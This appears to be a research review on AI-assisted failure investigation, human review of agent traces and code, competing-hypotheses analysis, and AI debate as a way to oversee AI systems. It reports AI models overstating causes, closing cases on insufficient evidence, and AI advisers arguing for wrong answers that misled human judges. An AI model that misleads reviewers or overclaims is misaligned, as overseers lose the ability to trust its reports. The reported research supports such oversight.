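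When a model did commit early, the share of correct diagnoses was at least 15 percentage points lower, which made a correct diagnosis at least 45% less likely. Early commitment may not have caused all of this difference, since a confusing fault could lead a model both to fix on one idea and to get it wrong. GPT-5 was also instructed to treat the right answer as context only, which suggests that it could see which diagnoses had failed. An AI judge with that knowledge may be as prone to hindsight bias as the investigators Jervis criticised.

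A correct diagnosis did not guarantee a sound explanation either. On the easier of the two systems, the model Qwen 3 32B, working step by step, ranked the right cause first in 29% of runs. But the route it gave for how the fault spread from its first choice was possible in only 11% of runs, so at least 18 of every 29 correct diagnoses came with an impossible route. A reviewer who checked one of those routes would have had good reason to reject the right answer.

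Riddell and colleagues chose six open models that companies can run on their own computers, and far stronger ones now exist. The best of the six ranked the right cause first in only 31% of runs on the easier system and 3.5% on the harder one. The percentages in the table are therefore a poor guide to how often current models make these errors.

### When should an investigator close a case?

Official investigators often finish without finding a cause, and say so in their reports. Bi, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, tested whether AI investigators can recognise such cases. They built 731 case files from reports on transport accidents, chemical accidents and vehicle defects, and from records of server failures at a large internet company. The AI investigator starts with a few items of evidence and neutral titles for the rest, and can request more over up to 15 rounds.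 It must then either close the case by naming a cause or leave it open and say what evidence is missing.

One file concerned a small plane that failed to climb on two take-offs and hit trees on the third. A later test found a weak engine cylinder, but nobody had supervised the test, and the maintenance records were unavailable. The official finding was a partial loss of engine power for undetermined reasons. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote that it could not determine the precise mechanical reason for the problem, but still closed the case.

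The main test used 64 cases from published reports, of which 23 had an official cause and 41 did not. Gemini identified the right cause, as far as the official report had established one, in 84% of cases. It correctly closed all 23 cases with an official cause, but it also closed 17 of the 41 that investigators had left undetermined. It was evidently better at finding causes than at noticing when the evidence was insufficient.

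A high share of correct decisions may not show that a model judges evidence well, because the model may only have learned which agencies tend to reach conclusions. Most of the American aviation and vehicle-defect files ended without a cause, while most files from the other accident investigators ended with one. A rule based only on where a file came from would have been right 83.0% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of case, compared with 79.3% for Gemini, which had read the evidence.

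Bi and colleagues dealt with this by removing evidence from the 23 cases that had an official cause. They made two versions of each file. One lacked the items on which the conclusion rested, and the control lacked the same number of other items. Both came from the same agency and were equally long, so an investigator that relied on agency or length would treat the two versions alike. One that relied on the evidence should close the control more often.

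In the payment example, an engineer could make two copies of the logs, delete the entries that the AI report cites from one and the same number of unrelated entries from the other, and ask the agent to investigate both. If it blames the update just as confidently in both cases, the cited entries were not the reason for its confidence.

The table shows how often each AI investigator closed the two versions. The last column shows the probability that the crucial evidence was present, given that the investigator closed the case. This calculation uses Bayes' rule and assumes that, before learning this, a reader thinks the evidence is equally likely to be present or missing.

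| Investigator | Closed the control | Closed without the crucial evidence | Probability that the evidence was present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 93% | 87% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 93% | 52% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on examples | 52% | 26% | 67% |
| The same model, then rewarded for right decisions | 77% | 61% | 56% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 83% | 35% | 70% |

Gemini was about as likely to close a case when the file lacked the crucial evidence as when the file contained it. GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did much better, but the test favoured it because the researchers defined the crucial evidence as whatever GPT-6 Sol had cited in its conclusions. With only 23 cases, the trained model's advantage over Gemini could be due to chance. Some files may also have contained enough other evidence to justify a conclusion, or repeated the deleted facts elsewhere. The trained model's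 advantage over Gemini was clearer in the 20 cases where a check found no such repetition, a set that also included server failures.

The training used 545 example investigations written by GPT-6 Sol. Many ended with no cause identified, and when the researchers excluded these, the trained model closed every case. Each example also contained a running list that marked every hypothesis as open, favoured or weakened. Without the list, the model's decisions were at least as accurate, but removing the crucial evidence lowered its closure rate by only 9 percentage points, compared with 26 with the list.

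The model trained on examples closed only 45% of the cases that had an official cause, so its restraint would have left more than half of the solvable cases unsolved. When it left a case open, it identified the specific missing evidence only 32% of the time. A general statement that more evidence is needed doesn't much help an engineer decide whether to test a disk or call the network provider.

The researchers then trained the model further, rewarding it only for deciding correctly whether to close a case. It now closed 81% of the cases with a cause and left open 85% of those without one. But its decisions depended less on the crucial evidence, and the share of its answers that addressed alternative explanations fell from 38% to 17%. A company that trains an AI investigator only on its verdicts could get better verdicts but reports that are harder to review.

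The study's most striking figure is less certain because it depends on which model judged the answers. GPT-6 Sol marked 91% of Gemini's answers, and 35% of the trained model's, as presenting something as established when the evidence only suggested it. When Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, judged the same answers, the figures were 55% and 11%. GPT-6 Sol had also written the training examples, so it may have favoured a model that wrote as it did. The trained model still overstated its evidence much less often than Gemini under both judges.

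### Causal stories from sensor data

An AI system can describe its evidence accurately and still claim more than the evidence supports when explaining it. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, using records of American college students' sleep, movement, phone use and mood. They asked three small language models to explain days when a student's activity, sleep or mood was well below that student's usual level. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked each of the 14,922 explanations against 16 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the explanation named a cause that the data did not support.

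The researchers call such failures "epistemic overreach", meaning that an explanation implies more than the available evidence justifies. The models usually described the unusual day correctly and kept events in the right order, but then added a reason such as stress, fatigue or social withdrawal. A day with little movement is consistent with stress, but also with a cold, heavy rain or a phone left on a desk. Like the slow requests in the payment logs, the sensor data fit the proposed explanation but did not support it over the alternatives.

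When the researchers simply asked for an explanation, the average answer failed between two and three of the 16 checks. The checks on causes produced the most failures, at 30% to 39% depending on the group of students. Instructions to stay within the evidence and admit what was missing lowered the overall failure rate by about 40%. The instructions helped GPT-5-nano much more than Qwen 2.5, which improved by only 6% in one group.

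More data did not reliably help. In two of the three groups, the models overreached less when they received the fullest records. In the third, they overreached just as much after the researchers added class schedules and assignment deadlines. A model can build an explanation around a deadline even if nothing shows that the deadline affected the student's sleep. Riddell and her colleagues saw a similar problem in the cloud systems, where their models often did better without the records of calls between components.

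Zhu and colleagues' audit uses a strict standard. In one of their two requests, they asked what may have caused the unusual day, which invites a guess, yet they argue that even a cautious phrase such as "may suggest stress" can be overreach. Two of the researchers agreed only 75% of the time on whether an explanation overreached at all. Nobody knows why the students had these unusual days, so some of the unsupported explanations may have been true. A guess can be useful to an investigator who treats it as something to test, but it becomes harmful when a reader cannot tell it apart from what the data show.

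### Checking an agent's trace

Nobody had to act on the texts that these audits graded. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people who had to decide whether an agent was right. It reports three studies run at Microsoft Research, each with 12 people. The agent, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks in a web browser and records its plan, actions and reasons in a trace, with summaries and screenshots. A trace resembles a narrative, but it explains how the agent reached its answer rather than why something failed.

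In one task in the first study, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them arrived at the right answer. Many participants found the trace long and repetitive, and several looked beyond the final answer only if something in it seemed unlikely.

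Another participant, who was ordering food, read in the trace that the agent had put three items in the basket, but the basket contained two. A reviewer cannot find this kind of error from the trace alone, however carefully she reads it.

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with its claims linked to screenshots, and a checklist of which requirements the agent had met and what it had assumed. The 12 participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged finished tasks with each kind of summary and could always open the full trace.

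| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of steps | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Text with linked screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

People did best with the checklist, but they also spent a third longer on each task. The comparison is weak because each kind of summary came with different tasks, only two of which had wrong answers. The flowchart tasks may have been harder. The percentages for wrong answers also rest on 23 judgments each, so even the gap between 39% and 65% could be due to chance.

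When people accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they could have followed a similar one. But a sensible plan is weak evidence that the answer is right, because an agent can open the right website and still misread the price.

Seeing the process did help people notice when a step was missing. One participant correctly rejected an answer because the agent had never checked whether the person who wrote a review had a child, as the task required. A summary of steps can reveal that a step is missing while hiding a mistake within another step. The engineer might notice that nobody had tested the disk, but not that the agent had misread the result of a test.

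Several participants also wanted to know which sources the agent had ignored and what it had looked for but not found. One complained that "we can only validate by the path they go through", although the web had many other sources. This is how a reviewer experiences neglect of alternatives. The participants liked the list of assumptions partly because it showed them where the agent could have chosen differently.

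The third study tested a new interface built around requirements and assumptions. It helped people find errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. When people missed an error, the interface left them more confident that the agent was right, by about 0.85 standard deviations. The study had only 12 participants, so both estimates are imprecise. The time saved is a benefit, but a reviewer who is more confident in a wrong answer has less reason to look again or ask a colleague, so the interface could make premature closure worse.

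The first two studies had no group that saw only the agent's answer, so they cannot show whether the trace made people more or less likely to accept errors. Seeing a model's full working seemed to help the people in Palod's experiment, but the working explained a single exam answer, which is much easier to follow than dozens of actions on several websites.

### Code that passes its checks

A programmer can test an agent's code by running it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete Python tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made an automatic check fail, and sometimes had a silent defect that passed the checks. The researchers recorded whether people found the defect, where they looked, what they clicked and how their heart rate changed.

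People readily recognised faulty code when a check failed. They often missed the silent defects, and many remained highly confident when they did. Some ran only generic checks, others never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and others produced that evidence but misread it. Stopping after generic checks is premature closure, even if the person ran many of them. Misreading the evidence may be closer to anchoring, if people misread it because they already believed the code worked.

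A check is useful only if its result could change how likely an error seems. Suppose a programmer thinks there is a 20% chance that the code has a particular defect. If a generic check passes whether or not the defect is there, the chance stays at 20% however many times she runs it. Now suppose a targeted test always passes correct code and fails 90% of the time when the defect is present. If the code passes that test once, the chance drops to about 2%. Someone who only counted her checks would still give her more credit for running the generic one five times than for running the targeted one once.

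The result resembles Skitka's flight simulator study, in which students missed many events that the automated aid did not announce. It is good evidence that people rely on alarms to decide when to look closely. It is weaker evidence about narratives, because a person who sees a failed check also learns that the code is wrong.

Dissanayake and colleagues had first interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they accepted its output without careful evaluation. Many described this as a deliberate choice. They checked less when little was at stake, when they were short of time or when the system had been reliable so far. One said they became "mindless" once they knew the system was doing a good job. Checking less can be sensible for a low-stakes task, but a system's success at easy tasks may also lead people to check less just before a hard one.

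Others realised only later that they had stopped paying attention. One user became careful again after an AI system cited an article that did not exist. Another described long exchanges with a coding agent that consisted mostly of approving its work or telling it to fix whatever had failed. Such a user would look very active in a log of messages, which is another reason to be cautious about the mouse clicks recorded in the MIT Solve experiment.

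### From a flawed report to a flawed decision

Some of an AI investigator's mistakes are easier for a reviewer to find than others. If the report on the payment failure quotes a log entry that does not exist, the engineer can search for it. If the report describes an impossible route between two programs, she can check the route against a map of the system. But if it quotes a real entry and attributes the failure to the update without good reason, her search will only confirm that the entry exists. To see the problem, she has to ask what else could have produced it.

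In the cloud study, invented evidence was common, but unsupported causal claims were more common. A rule requiring reviewers to check every citation would therefore catch many errors but miss even more. Better models may make a larger share of errors hard to find, if they stop inventing log entries before they stop drawing conclusions too early. Gemini's results suggest this pattern, since it usually identified the right cause but often closed cases that the official investigators had left open.

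Combining results from the two kinds of study gives a rough estimate of how many of these errors would reach a final decision. Gemini named a cause in 41% of the cases that the official investigators had left undetermined. In Microsoft's second study, people misjudged between 35% and 61% of the agent's wrong answers, depending on the summary. If both rates applied to the same work, reviewers would approve an unsupported cause in about 14 to 25 of every 100 undetermined cases.

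Multiplying the rates in this way assumes that reviewers are equally likely to miss any of the AI system's errors, which is probably false. Zhu and colleagues argue that the risk of overreach is greatest when the data are rich enough to suggest a plausible explanation but not to establish it. The reviewers in Microsoft's study were most easily misled when the agent's process looked reasonable. If the same cases mislead both the AI system and the reviewer, review will catch fewer errors than the calculation suggests.

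Expertise could shift the figure in the opposite direction. The people in Microsoft's first two studies worked at a technology company and were not specialists in aquarium prices. An experienced accident investigator would know how much a missing maintenance record matters. The radiologists who read GPT-4's step-by-step arguments rejected most of its wrong diagnoses.

None of these studies compared the decisions of people who read a wrong AI-written account of a failure with those of people who saw only the wrong cause. An experiment could give engineers a past incident whose cause is known and let them request logs and run tests. One group would read a full report that wrongly blames a faulty update, another would see only the words "faulty update", and a third would work without either.

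Such an experiment would need many engineers. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 40% of those who see only the cause fail to test the disk, compared with 45% of those who read the report. The researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the figure for those who read the report were 60%, about 95 in each group would be enough. Studies with 12 or 36 participants can show how people make mistakes, but they are too small to show how much of the error comes from the narrative unless each person reviews many incidents.

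## Tests of listing competing hypotheses

An engineer who has read a mistaken report about the payment failure needs a reminder of the other possible causes. Intelligence analysts have the same problem with their own first ideas. Many in the United States and Britain now learn analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which is one way to meet Directive 203's requirement that they assess alternatives. Agencies adopted ACH because it seemed sensible, and psychologists have tested it only a few times.

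### How the table works

Richards Heuer, who developed ACH for American intelligence analysts, set it out in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his 1999 book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. He thought that most analysts start with the answer they suspect, look for evidence that supports it and stop when they find some. They can gather a lot of support this way without noticing that most of it fits other explanations equally well. His method has eight steps:

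1. List all the reasonable hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who see the problem differently.
2. List the evidence, including your own assumptions and anything you would expect to see but haven't.
3. Draw a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and judge how well it fits each hypothesis.
4. Reword the hypotheses if necessary, and remove evidence that doesn't help to tell them apart.
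5. Work down each column and try to reject hypotheses instead of confirming them.
6. Check how much the conclusion depends on a few items that could be wrong.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the unlikely ones.
8. Say what future events would change the conclusion.

The table below applies this to the payment failure and adds some invented evidence. It uses the scale from later versions of ACH, which runs from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent).

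| Evidence | Faulty update | Failing disk | Traffic surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' payments failed | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Requests slowed, then timed out | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Failures began minutes after the update | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Errors continued on a server after the engineer removed the update | −2 | +1 | 0 |
| Visitor numbers were normal that night | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| **Total of the minus scores** | **−2** | **0** | **−3** |

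The failed payments fit all three causes, so the engineer deletes that row at step 4. If she then added up the plus scores, the update would beat the disk 3 to 2. But the minus scores favour the disk, because nothing in the table counts against it. Heuer preferred the minus scores because anyone can compile a long list of evidence consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis, whereas one clearly inconsistent item may be enough to reject it.

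He also warned analysts not to drop a hypothesis just because they had no evidence for it. In 1998, American intelligence agencies saw no sign that India was about to test nuclear weapons, but India then tested them. If India had been hiding its preparations, analysts would not have expected to see any sign of them. Similarly, an AI report that mentions no disk errors is weak evidence against a failing disk if the AI system never opened the disk's records.

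Heuer wrote that the narrative essay, the usual form of an intelligence report, "does not lend itself to comparative evaluation of competing hypotheses". Discussing alternatives makes a report longer, and many analysts felt it weakened their argument.

### Army analysts and a battleship explosion

*Expert decision-making in evolving situations* (Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner, 1989) provides some of the evidence that analysts need such help. In the study, pairs of US Army intelligence analysts predicted which of three routes an enemy would take to attack. They then received three batches of 15 reports. In each batch, three reports supported one of the two most likely routes, three supported the other, and nine were neutral. This gave the analysts little reason to become more confident in their first choice, but their confidence tended to rise. They usually recognised contradictory reports as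 contradictory but gave them less weight than supporting ones, and sometimes dismissed them as enemy deception.

Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or favour evidence for what one already believes, can produce anchoring. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) tested whether analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) reduces this bias. The participants were 24 employees of a research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. They considered three possible causes of a 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa: a crewman ramming gunpowder into the gun too hard, a spark from friction, and sabotage by the gun captain. They read 60 items of evidence in four batches and divided 100 points among the causes after each batch. Twelve participants learned ACH and filled in a table as they read. The others read without a table and rated the evidence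 only at the end.

The researchers had arranged the evidence so that friction looked weakest at first but had the least evidence against it by the end. The ACH group raised friction from 23 points to 32 on average, while the others lowered it from 30 to 29. That difference could be due to chance, and both groups still gave the most points to the rammed gunpowder. Their preference for gunpowder is weak evidence of anchoring, because the full set of evidence favoured friction only slightly by the researchers' ratings, so the ACH group's final split of 36, 32 and 32 may have been reasonable.

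Participants showed a clearer bias in how they weighed evidence. The table shows the correlation between their confidence in a cause and how strongly they thought the next batch of evidence supported it. A higher correlation suggests that earlier beliefs had more influence on how they judged new evidence.

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Former or current analysts | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| No analytic experience | 0.19 | 0.77 |

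ACH seems to have helped beginners a great deal but not experienced analysts. However, only five beginners worked without ACH, and the statistical test counted each person nine times, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The beginners without ACH also rated the evidence after reaching their final view, which could have influenced their ratings. The researchers found no such effect among the experienced participants but could not rule it out among the beginners.

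*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008) is a journal article on the same experiment, so it should not count as a second success for ACH with beginners.

Later tests were no more encouraging. One experiment tested the version of ACH that Britain's Cabinet Office taught to intelligence analysts, using a scenario adapted from the American intelligence on Iraq's weapons. The method did not significantly reduce confirmation bias, but the experiment would have detected a medium-sized benefit less than half the time. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2020), participants with and without ACH gave more importance to evidence of innocence than to evidence of guilt, contrary to the paper's prediction. Because they showed no bias towards guilt, the experiment could not show whether ACH would have reduced it. The participants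 using ACH also seem not to have applied it properly.

### Fifty British analysts and four tribes

The largest test on working analysts produced two papers about the same 50 people, so the papers are not independent confirmation of each other. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) analysed the probabilities the analysts gave. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined the analysts' written working. The analysts worked for a British intelligence organisation and had an average of 14 months' experience. Half received a half-day's training in ACH before the task, and the other half received it afterwards.

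Participants had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics were in each, such as being under 40 or speaking a certain language. If the characteristics are independent of one another within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives a 46% chance that he was a Conda, 31% a Dengo, 15% a Bango and 8% an Acanda.

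| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the likeliest tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Took account of how diagnostic the evidence was | 80% | 32% |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 12% | 52% |
| Total probability given to the four tribes | 177% | 154% |
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |

The differences in the last two rows could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that ACH made the analysts less accurate. The analysts trained in ACH did understand the evidence better, but they didn't reach better conclusions. Their ratings of each characteristic's usefulness had a correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of it, compared with 0.17 for the untrained analysts. But the ACH-trained analysts whose ratings best matched that measure were hardly more accurate in their conclusions than the rest of their group.

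One reason may be that ACH has no step for setting starting probabilities. An analyst who applied Bayes' rule correctly to the 12 characteristics but ignored the population shares would put Acanda first, at about 36%, because the man resembles an Acanda slightly more than a Conda. But Acandas are 5% of the population, which makes Acanda the least likely of the four answers. The same omission could matter in a fault investigation if an AI system describes a rare failure whose symptoms match the logs perfectly.

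The trained analysts also did not fully follow the method. Only five of the 25 followed the rule to count just the inconsistent evidence, and only one scored the evidence consistently. Nine reached a final conclusion that did not match their own table. The results are therefore a fair measure of what a half-day's training achieves, but a poorer measure of how well ACH would work if people followed it.

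The task was also a poor test of whether ACH stops people from neglecting alternatives, which was the problem Heuer most wanted to solve. It named all four possible answers, so the analysts didn't have to think of any (though two of those trained in ACH still failed to identify all four), and it gave them no persuasive first account to resist. Dhami and colleagues reply that real cases are harder, and they see no reason why ACH should help there if it fails on an easy problem. But a method for resisting a favourite theory can only help people who have one. The experiment is still good evidence that ACH doesn't improve how people weigh probabilities.

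### Correcting and averaging the answers

Mandel and colleagues had more success by adjusting the analysts' numbers afterwards. The man could belong to only one tribe, so the four probabilities should have added up to 100%. If an analyst gives 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, which total 120%, the smallest correction is to take five points off each. Such corrections cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced it further, to 9 points.

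Much of that improvement arises because averaging pulls extreme answers towards the middle, whatever the analysts know. The researchers found that averaging reduced the error of randomly generated answers by about as much. Someone who knew nothing and gave each tribe 25% would have had an average error of 13.5 points, less than the typical analyst's error even after correction. The average of all 50 analysts' answers was about a third better than that. It was also better at ranking the tribes, which averaging random answers could not achieve, so the analysts had some useful knowledge between them.

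Averaging three people's estimates achieved most of the reduction in error, and an organisation could get three estimates for an important decision. But averaging does not remove errors that people share. If three engineers read the same AI report and each rates the update 20 points too likely, their average will also be 20 points too high. To avoid this, they would need to make their estimates before reading the report or work from different evidence.

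Discussion can have a similar problem. *The CACHE study* (2008) compared people who analysed a case alone, in groups with differing views and in groups with similar views. Bias fell among those working alone and in the mixed groups, but grew in the like-minded groups. Everyone used a version of ACH, so the study does not show whether ACH helped, but filling in the table together did not stop bias from growing among people who already agreed. The groups were small teams of students, and Dhami and colleagues put the number of groups at nine.

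### Criticisms and the case for a written record

The rule about minus scores discards useful evidence. In the payment table, the failures began minutes after the update, but this does not affect the ranking because it contradicts neither of the other causes. Suppose this timing is eight times as likely if the update caused the failures as if the disk did. The test on one server favoured the disk by the same factor, so the two items cancel out and the update is again more likely than the disk, by five to three, yet ACH still ranks the disk first.

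An engineer might object that the timing is inconsistent with a failing disk and score it −2, which would tie the two causes. The method gives no way to decide who is right, because it doesn't define "consistent" precisely. Mandel and colleagues illustrate the problem with three analysts who agree that five items count weakly against one hypothesis and three items count more strongly against another. The first hypothesis scores −5, while the second scores −6, −5 or −3 depending on how readily each analyst uses −2, so the three analysts rank the hypotheses in three different ways.

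Heuer anticipated part of this, calling the count of minuses "only a rough ranking" and telling analysts to weigh the important items themselves. He also suggested replacing the symbols with the probability of seeing each item if the hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule uses these probabilities, so an analyst who did this and added a starting probability for each hypothesis would have little need for the scoring rule.

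A table with one row per item also makes it easy to count the same evidence twice. An analyst in 2002 who gave each of Curveball's reports its own row would have had almost 100 entries against the hypothesis that Iraq had no mobile weapons factories, all from one man. Analysts are supposed to question their most important evidence in Step 6, but the arithmetic doesn't show when several rows share a source.

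For a reviewer of AI reports, the table's most serious weakness is that it can only compare the causes someone has put in it. Without the disk's column, the update would have the best score (−2 against −3 for the traffic surge), and the engineer would have a methodical-looking argument for the wrong cause. The experiment with the car that would not start showed that people make little allowance for causes missing from a list. To address this, Heuer recommended having a varied group suggest hypotheses before anyone judged them.

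Defenders of ACH can accept much of this and still value the record it leaves. Heuer argued that the table shows what an analyst considered and lets colleagues who disagree find the exact entry they dispute, though he never promised that the method would produce the right answer. An engineer may find it easier to identify a score she disputes in the table than a wrong sentence in a two-page narrative.

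The British experiment offers mixed support for this defence. Nine trained analysts reached conclusions that contradicted their tables, so the tables did not faithfully record how they decided. But a supervisor could easily have seen the contradictions and asked about them. That would be useful even if ACH did not make analysts more accurate, though agencies teach it on the much stronger claim that it does.

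### Questioning each step of an explanation

A different exercise starts from an explanation someone has already proposed. In Lehner, Adelman and colleagues' *Confirmation Bias in the Analysis of Remote Sensing Data*, ten specialists judged whether readings from airborne sensors supported a claim, such as that a chemical plant was leaking ethylene glycol. Five used a form to write out the chain of causes from the leak to the sensor reading and to list, for each link, what else could have produced the same result. The chemical might be left over from an earlier spill, a similar substance might absorb light in the same way, or the sensor might be faulty. They also listed reasons why a real leak might not show up. The other five worked as usual.

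Each person judged three true claims and three false ones. On the false claims, people with the form were right in 13 of 15 judgments, compared with 8 of 15 for the others. On the true claims, the scores were 13 and 12, so the form did not simply make people sceptical of everything. People with the form also thought of more alternative causes for the false claims, averaging 7.3 per problem compared with 2.7 for the others.

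This result is promising but needs repeating, because each group had only five people. The specialists who used the form also spent longer on each problem, 31 minutes instead of 19, and some of the benefit may have come from the extra time. Even so, the experiment is closer to reviewing an AI report than the tests of ACH are, because the specialists had to check a claim that someone else supplied. They were also experienced, whereas ACH helped only beginners in the battleship experiment.

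The engineer could use the same exercise on the AI report. The report says that the update slowed the servers, the slow servers made requests time out, and the timeouts lost customers' payments. Asking what else could slow a server would lead her fairly directly to the disk. She wouldn't need to invent a complete rival theory of the night's events, which the first step of ACH requires.

### Alternatives written by AI

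An AI system could list the alternative causes in seconds, which would save the engineer those 12 minutes, and its list might include causes outside her experience. But the specialists who used the form did better than those without it even though about 15% of what they wrote in the boxes for alternative causes made no logical sense. Lehner and colleagues conclude that the benefit came from the thinking the form prompted. If so, a form that an AI system has already filled in could lose most of its value, because the engineer would read alternatives instead of looking for them.

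The few experiments in which people read AI-written alternatives are inconclusive. The two-sided explanations in Palod's experiment may have helped people reject wrong answers, but radiologists who received GPT-4's five likeliest diagnoses seemed worse at rejecting wrong answers than those who read an argument for just one. The list of five also gave a brief case for each diagnosis but left out the evidence against it, which an ACH table would include.

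Keeping a list of hypotheses may help the AI investigator more than it helps the reader. In Bi and colleagues' study, a model's decisions to close a case depended more on the crucial evidence when its training examples included such a list. This is closer to what Heuer wanted than anything the British analysts achieved with their tables, but the same model left many solvable cases open.

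## One AI adviser compared with two that disagree

The engineer could ask a second AI system to argue against the first one's report instead of asking for a list of other causes. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a formal version of this, called debate, as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do decides which is right. The researchers assumed that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so a system trained to win debates would learn to argue for the truth.

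Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can question it. They assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time, without telling the judge when. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge. The engineer with her single report is too, although her AI system is probably right more than half the time.

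### Stories the judge could not read

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used people as the advisers, mostly members of New York University's debate team. The advisers had read a science-fiction story and argued about a difficult question on it, which had one right and one wrong answer. The judge had not read the story and saw only the arguments and short quotations from it, which software marked as genuine. The judge decided when to stop and lost a few points for each extra round. The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4 as the adviser.

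Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave 21 trained judges a similar task in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The advisers were copies of GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote 16 versions of each argument and used the one a model rated most persuasive. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

| Advisers | No adviser | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
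| People (Michael and colleagues) | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Debate made no detectable difference with GPT-4, perhaps because GPT-4 was poor at misleading judges. When GPT-4 was the only adviser, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer and 74% if it argued for the right one. Human advisers who argued for the wrong answer misled the judge 40% of the time.

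Khan's experiment also separates the effect of an argument from the effect of a bare recommendation. The consultant's answer was right only half the time, so knowing the answer alone could not have helped the judges. The rise from 60% to 78% must have come from the arguments and quotations. In the MIT Solve experiment, by contrast, most of GPT-4's influence came from its recommendation. Khan and colleagues also limited both kinds of transcript to 900 words, so the judges in debates did not have more to read.

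Michael and colleagues found that in about half of the consultancies where the judge chose wrongly, the judge never got the crucial evidence from the adviser, who was defending the wrong answer. A second adviser defending the right answer would have had strong reason to present it.

But in a third of the failed debates, about eight, the judge did something close to premature closure, stopping after a single round or immediately after switching sides, before anyone could answer the argument that had just persuaded the judge. The penalty for extra rounds may have encouraged this. The researchers suggest requiring at least one more round in both situations.

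### Judges with opinions of their own

An engineer may already suspect the update before reading an explanation, whereas nobody has a prior opinion about the plot of an obscure story. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied 68 people, half with mainstream views about Covid-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether specific claims about the disease were true, before and after hearing from one or two copies of GPT-4o that could cite scientific sources. There were 448 sessions with one copy and 448 with two.

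The judges were right 70.1% of the time after debate and 60.0% after consultancy. The consultancy average combines two large and opposite effects, one when the adviser was right and one when the adviser was wrong.

| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser, arguing for the truth | 62% | 84% |
| One adviser, arguing for a falsehood | 61% | 37% |
| Two advisers in debate | 63% | 70% |

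A single adviser moved judges about as far towards a falsehood as towards the truth. They accepted 84% of the true positions and 63% of the false ones, which shows some ability to tell the difference, but a 21-point gap is not much protection. Debate moved them less, and on average towards the truth.

Among people with mainstream views, debate between two AI advisers led to accuracy 15 percentage points higher than consultancy with one. Among sceptics, the gap was under five points and could be due to chance. Sceptics became more accurate after debates, from 62% to 69%, but they also improved after consultancies, so the experiment is weak evidence that they need a second adviser who disagrees with the first.

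A larger, later study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), tested 507 people with a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, as the adviser. The questions were about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as the history of supersonic airliners. About half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic, and each took part in only one session.

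Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who had a consultant. These figures are too weak to support the paper's title. The percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, small enough that the nine-point gap in final accuracy could be due to chance. The debate group also happened to start well below 50%, so part of its gain may be a return to the level of guessing, and its final score is not reliably better than guessing.

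Carro and colleagues found that when several people read the same debate and then voted, the share of groups with the right answer rose from 43% to 63%. Letting people discuss a debate after reading it did not improve the results (63.0% before and 62.2% after).

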